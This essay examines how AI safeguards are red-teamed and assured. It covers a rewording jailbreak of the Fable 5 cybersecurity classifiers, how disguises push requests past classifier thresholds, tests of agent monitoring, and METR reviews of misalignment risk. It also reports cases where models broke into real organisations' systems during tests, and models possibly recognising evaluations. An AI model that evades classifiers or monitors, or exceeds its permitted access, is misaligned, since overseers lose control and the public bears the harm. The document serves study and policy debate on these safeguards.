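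About 100 security professionals agreed, signing an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, which said that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris also signed it, and called the order a misreading of the paper. She told the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the paper reported no new flaws in real code. Her opinion carries the most weight because she had read the paper, although Anthropic had chosen her to do so. She said the other signatories hadn't read the paper, so their letter is good evidence that defenders need such models, but not of what Amazon had found.

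Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also proves less than it seems to. Amazon used known and planted flaws, which is a sensible way to check whether a model will look for flaws at all. But if those flaws are easy, strong and weak models will both find them, and the test can't show whether the same request would make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require asking Fable 5 to fix code whose flaws weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post doesn't describe such a test.

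Anthropic's account also became less favourable over time. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so the code was probably of little use to an attacker. Still, Anthropic says it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit writing.

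The available evidence shows a real failure of the safeguard but little harm. That would have justified an urgent test on harder code. It is a much weaker reason to cut off every user, though officials may have had unpublished information.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of the classifiers rests on what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

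| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin consists of the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block. In an invented example, a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score at least 70. If it blocks scores of 70 and above, a dangerous request that scores 75 can get through with a disguise that lowers its score by 10 points. If it blocks scores of 40 and above, the disguised request scores 65 and is still blocked. The same disguise would let through a request that scored 45, but that request was probably harmless. Anthropic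 made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it classifies the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones that only let through requests in the margin.

A margin protects against a disguise only if the disguise lowers the classifier's score by less than the margin. A disguise that lowered the score by 40 points would get the dangerous request through. The margin also works only if the classifier ranks requests in roughly the right order of danger, and a request like "fix this code" can look entirely ordinary whatever the user plans to do with the answer.

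Users noticed at once that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, saying that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security researcher found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

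In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 had refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Both this result and the complaints can be accurate. The test covered 16 general policy areas, not just the subjects that the new classifiers guard. It also ran with model switching turned on, so a harmless request that the classifiers diverted to Opus 4.8 would presumably have counted as answered, even though a user who chose Fable 5 for its extra ability loses that ability when switched to a weaker model.

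### The new classifier and its 99%

To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

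Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, what counted as an attempt, or who judged the results. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a block rate is above 99%, and more if some attempts get through. Even a very large test of this kind wouldn't show how well the classifier blocks new rewordings, because the figure describes a known technique that Anthropic had trained it to catch. Amazon's researchers had got around a refusal by rewording the request. A more useful figure would be the block rate after skilled attackers had spent a week rewording "fix this code".

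The 99% figure also doesn't measure how often an attacker gets no answer. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. For the easy flaws in Amazon's report, the new classifier may therefore change which model answers without much changing what the attacker learns. It would make a real difference for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which Amazon's report didn't cover.

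Anthropic says that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this kind of side effect, writing that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which was wrong if the 99% figure is accurate.

Anthropic later moved back towards her position. Its system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, says the model will allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though its classifiers otherwise still aim to block the same risky exchanges. The company also narrowed its biology safeguards. Choosing what to block is partly a commercial and political decision. A red team can test how well a classifier enforces that choice, but not whether the choice is right.

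The controls were lifted in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

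### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Much of the argument in June was about whether one jailbreak mattered, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

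A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
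- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets none.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. They might raise it because a narrow technique has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. This rule stops a developer from arguing down an embarrassing score.

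Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same output today would give an attacker zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Measuring a jailbreak against what attackers already have is reasonable, but it gives whoever decides what they have a great deal of power over the score. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad, easy and public it is. A developer that wants a low score can therefore get one without breaking the rule against lowering it, by finding a public model that can do the same thing. The draft also doesn't make clear whether a reviewer could still raise the level after scoring has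 stopped.

The score for Amazon's finding could depend on this choice. It would be zero if reviewers counted only the flaws that Fable 5 found, because weaker models found them too, so attackers gained nothing. The gain is unknown if reviewers judge the finding by what the same request might draw out of Fable 5 on harder code, which is closer to the government's apparent concern. Under the draft, reviewers measure what a jailbreak unblocks, but people could disagree about whether that means the examples in a report or everything the technique makes possible.

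The baseline also moves, partly because of what developers release. When one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less capability by jailbreaking other companies' models. Each developer can then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little, even as the total help available to attackers grows. The scale can't show that growth because it measures the additional risk from one jailbreak.

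Discoverability is the least stable of the four scores. A dangerous technique that only one trusted researcher knows scores zero on it, but a criminal could find the same technique the next day. Reviewers would need to rescore jailbreaks regularly and assume that others are looking for them. It would also help to have several outsiders score the same reports independently. If their scores often differed by two levels, developers and governments would be using the same terms without agreeing much on how to apply them.

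### Misuse after release

Once a model is public, the developer can also look for real attacks. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it told SecurityWeek that a review of recent use had found no case in which someone got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Such a review can miss attacks, because an attacker who asks for code repairs leaves records that look like a programmer's. The number of cases a developer detects is therefore a minimum.

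A model can be misused even when none of its answers is harmful. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba in June of trying to "illicitly" extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. This is called distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check the count. But if the accusation is correct, ordinary jailbreak tests would miss this kind of misuse, because each answer could have been harmless by itself. Fable 5 has classifiers for distillation attempts. To test them, a red team would have to imitate a large customer's traffic over weeks and measure how much a rival model improved before anyone noticed.

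## What developers state and what rules require

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, a reviewer Anthropic chose, and unnamed officials. Readers of developers' safety documents are often in a similar position. They can't repeat the tests, so they need to know what kind of evidence supports each claim and who else has checked it.

### Five kinds of evidence

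From weakest to strongest, a claim about a safeguard may rest on:

1. an assertion, with no test result;
2. a test on a fixed list of attacks;
3. an adaptive test by the developer's own attackers;
4. a test by outsiders, with their access and hours on record;
5. a new test after release, once the public has used the system or the developer has changed it.

The order is only rough, because two days of testing by outsiders can be weaker evidence than months of attacks by the developer's own staff, and a retest may cover only one technique.

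One document often mixes several kinds of claim. In the post that announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but gave no cost. In July, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its software would cost more than $14,200. This provides a measurement for part of Anthropic's claim, but only for fixed attacks. The 99% block rate in the same post comes from a retest of one technique. The post also cites government testers' praise for the safeguards, but does not include how many hours they spent, what access they had or their detailed results.

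Evidence also goes out of date when a developer changes a safeguard. After the release, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier so it would block fewer harmless questions. The company says it requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but the hours of testing on the original, broader classifier aren't automatically evidence that the new one does.

### Four developers' safeguards

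Outside tests with a stated length and level of access are rare, but OpenAI allowed one in the summer of 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes this three-week test of the software that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table lists their test alongside one for each of three other developers.

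| Developer and safeguard | Who tested it | Time and access | Result | Missing from the published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Its own staff, private testers, the US and UK governments | "Thousands of hours" in total | No universal jailbreak, some narrower ones | How the hours divide between testers |
| OpenAI: monitoring of its own agents | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks, with access to code, settings, documents and staff | New weaknesses | The full 61-page report |
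| Google: Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to prompt injection | Its own researchers, with Argon as the attacker | Up to 320 tries per scenario | Success in 34 of 100 scenarios | Tests with Google's safety classifiers switched on |
| SpaceXAI: Grok 4.5's safeguards against weapons and hacking requests | FAR.AI | 1,500 combinations of fixed attacks | 448 universal jailbreaks | Attacks that adapt to the model |

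The four tests cover different safeguards, so their results can't be used to rank the companies. The table does show how much the testers' access varied. Rein and Kaufman could read the monitoring code and interview about a dozen staff, while FAR.AI could only send requests to Grok and read the answers.

Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on 21 July and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. Those changes may have fixed some of the weaknesses, but the test provides no evidence that they did. For its public models, OpenAI relies heavily on its own adaptive attackers, such as GPT-Red.

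Google DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing a poor result for its own model. Google also joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape their developers' control. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

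SpaceXAI did not participate. A customer can consult FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests of Grok, but tests through the public service can't show how well a company monitors its own agents or whether anyone reads the alerts.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The format makes it harder to pass off a good test result as proof of something the test didn't measure.

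Suppose a company wants to show that releasing a model won't enable amateurs to make a chemical weapon. Its argument might depend on four claims:

1. Amateurs need detailed help with most of the steps.
2. The safeguards prevent them from getting that help.
3. The safeguards are running everywhere that amateurs can use the model.
4. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards, the company will block it before an amateur can finish the weapon.

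Red-team results mainly support the claim that safeguards prevent detailed help. If skilled testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, that is good evidence for the claim, as long as the testers were at least as capable and persistent as the amateurs. But even thousands of hours of attacks on a working classifier don't show that it always covered the traffic it was meant to check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier and that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

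The argument is also less certain than any of its parts. If the four claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%, leaving about a 19% chance that the argument fails somewhere. The chance of a disaster is much smaller, because an attacker would still have to exploit the failure.

Anthropic has moved towards this format for a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one internal review and one by METR.

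Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment in eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that any misalignment the company knows about would be expected to do little harm. The tests of its monitoring bear on a third claim, that the company's defences would probably prevent or limit a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour under testing weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In March, METR (2026) had raised the same doubt about an earlier report.

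### METR's check on Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the report's misalignment argument. The reviewers had read nothing but the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. That argument weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay just as good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

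The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every statement in the public version was true, someone who read only that version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

For this review, METR checked an argument and did not attack the monitoring, so the review is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works than Rein and Kaufman's inspection at OpenAI. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic reviewed it.

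Preparing for an outside check can expose gaps in a developer's own review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test, and found three. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. All four cases happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

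METR had far more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion.

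However, readers can check less of the November work themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

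### How independent is the checker?

Anthropic announced closer cooperation with outside evaluators in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

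Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no powers that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

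METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. But it has also agreed each time that the risk was low. It has not yet made a finding that would require Anthropic to stop using or selling a model, which would be the hardest test of its independence. The lack of formal power is a more serious problem, because an evaluator who depends on the company's permission can report that a safeguard is weak but can't make the company fix it.

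### What to keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Others could use a published jailbreak to attack a model, and details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions in November as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information protects Anthropic's business, but it could also delay dangerous models by slowing other developers.

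Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't yet rely on private judgments, even honest ones. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims standardised enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. A company may report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on them. Cotra thinks researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards, and that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

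Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not be enough, because many details should stay confidential and often need an expert to interpret them. They think auditors should see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

Cotra's objection is strongest for risks such as loss of control, where even experts with full access disagree about what the evidence means. Jailbreak testing is more mature. A developer can publish the number of testers, their hours and access, the version they attacked, the standard for success and how many attempts met it without revealing the attacks themselves, so the danger of publishing prompts doesn't justify withholding these details. The paper on Anthropic's first classifier bounty reported much of this information.

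The draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners rates confidential techniques as less severe, so a developer can lower a technique's score by persuading the tester not to publish it.

### Reporting an attack

Testers usually follow a norm from computer security, which is to tell the developer first, allow time for a repair and then publish. The team that extracted training data from ChatGPT and the team that extracted whole books from commercial models each waited 90 days. A deadline prevents a developer from delaying publication forever, but it doesn't guarantee a repair. The book-extraction method still worked on some systems when the 90 days ended.

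The norm of telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it is harder to apply to language models, because one attack may work on several companies' products. A tester who tells only one developer, then publishes, gives the others no time to respond. Publishing only the general mechanism and the success rate reduces the danger but makes the result harder for others to check.

Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. In June, it said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks. Methods that make Claude reveal its system prompt don't count, since the company publishes those prompts.

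Testers who work without an invitation also need legal protection. AI companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so an honest researcher could lose an account or be sued for finding a weakness. Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors", which would protect people who test in good faith and follow established practices. They want the protection to be conditional because a blanket exemption could leave nobody liable when careless research harms someone. For example, a safe harbor might cover a researcher who gets a model to write an attack and runs it on a test machine, but not one who runs it on a hospital's systems.

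### What is binding

The European Union has the clearest legal requirement to red-team AI models. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health or safety, to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law doesn't specify which tests count.

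The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It prioritizes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its safety chapter commits signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators for their tests or findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

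Emmerson and colleagues show how much a model's safety score can depend on the choice of test. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded each one in several ways, placed it in a simulated working situation and tested 18 models on the resulting prompts. A model that responds safely to four versions of a request and dangerously to the fifth might average 80 out of 100, but its worst-case score, which counts only the lowest score for each item, would be zero. Switching from the average to the worst case lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

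A developer could present either score as evidence, though neither covers adaptive attacks. The worst-case score is closer to what an attacker would look for, but it is more sensitive to faulty rewrites, because a single one can determine an item's score. In a blind check, a person judged that 17% of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the original harm.

US law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report, when they release a new model, how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. Developers therefore have a legal reason to be careful with safety claims, but they can comply without hiring an outside tester. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

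Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentary that includes his reply, also discusses a leaked bill, shared by Anthropic with Congress, that would have overridden much state law. The same critic objected that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. The main reason to put some duties in law is that a company can revise its own policy when keeping to it becomes burdensome.

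Most other American measures depend on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic, which helped the government as it developed the order. The company separately promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic also wants a shared industry standard, which it describes as voluntary. NIST's guidance, including the definitions and taxonomy of attacks described earlier, is also voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

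Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web reported that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and the US government did not sign.

### Levels of assurance

None of these rules tells a reader how much confidence to place in a particular audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

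| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, with wider checks of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
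| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on a document that Anthropic wrote, and seems closer to AAL-1. Its November assessment used extensive confidential data, and moves towards AAL-2. Neither could rule out that a company had deliberately hidden something important. Only the highest level is meant to rule that out.

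The paper also proposes ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Full reports would go to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see a redacted version. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, and might gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also subject those organisations to closer scrutiny.

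Brundage and colleagues want every audit to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An audit of Fable 5's biology safeguards, for instance, might have expired when Anthropic rewrote the classifier. Under such a rule, a developer citing the old result would also have to say that it had expired.
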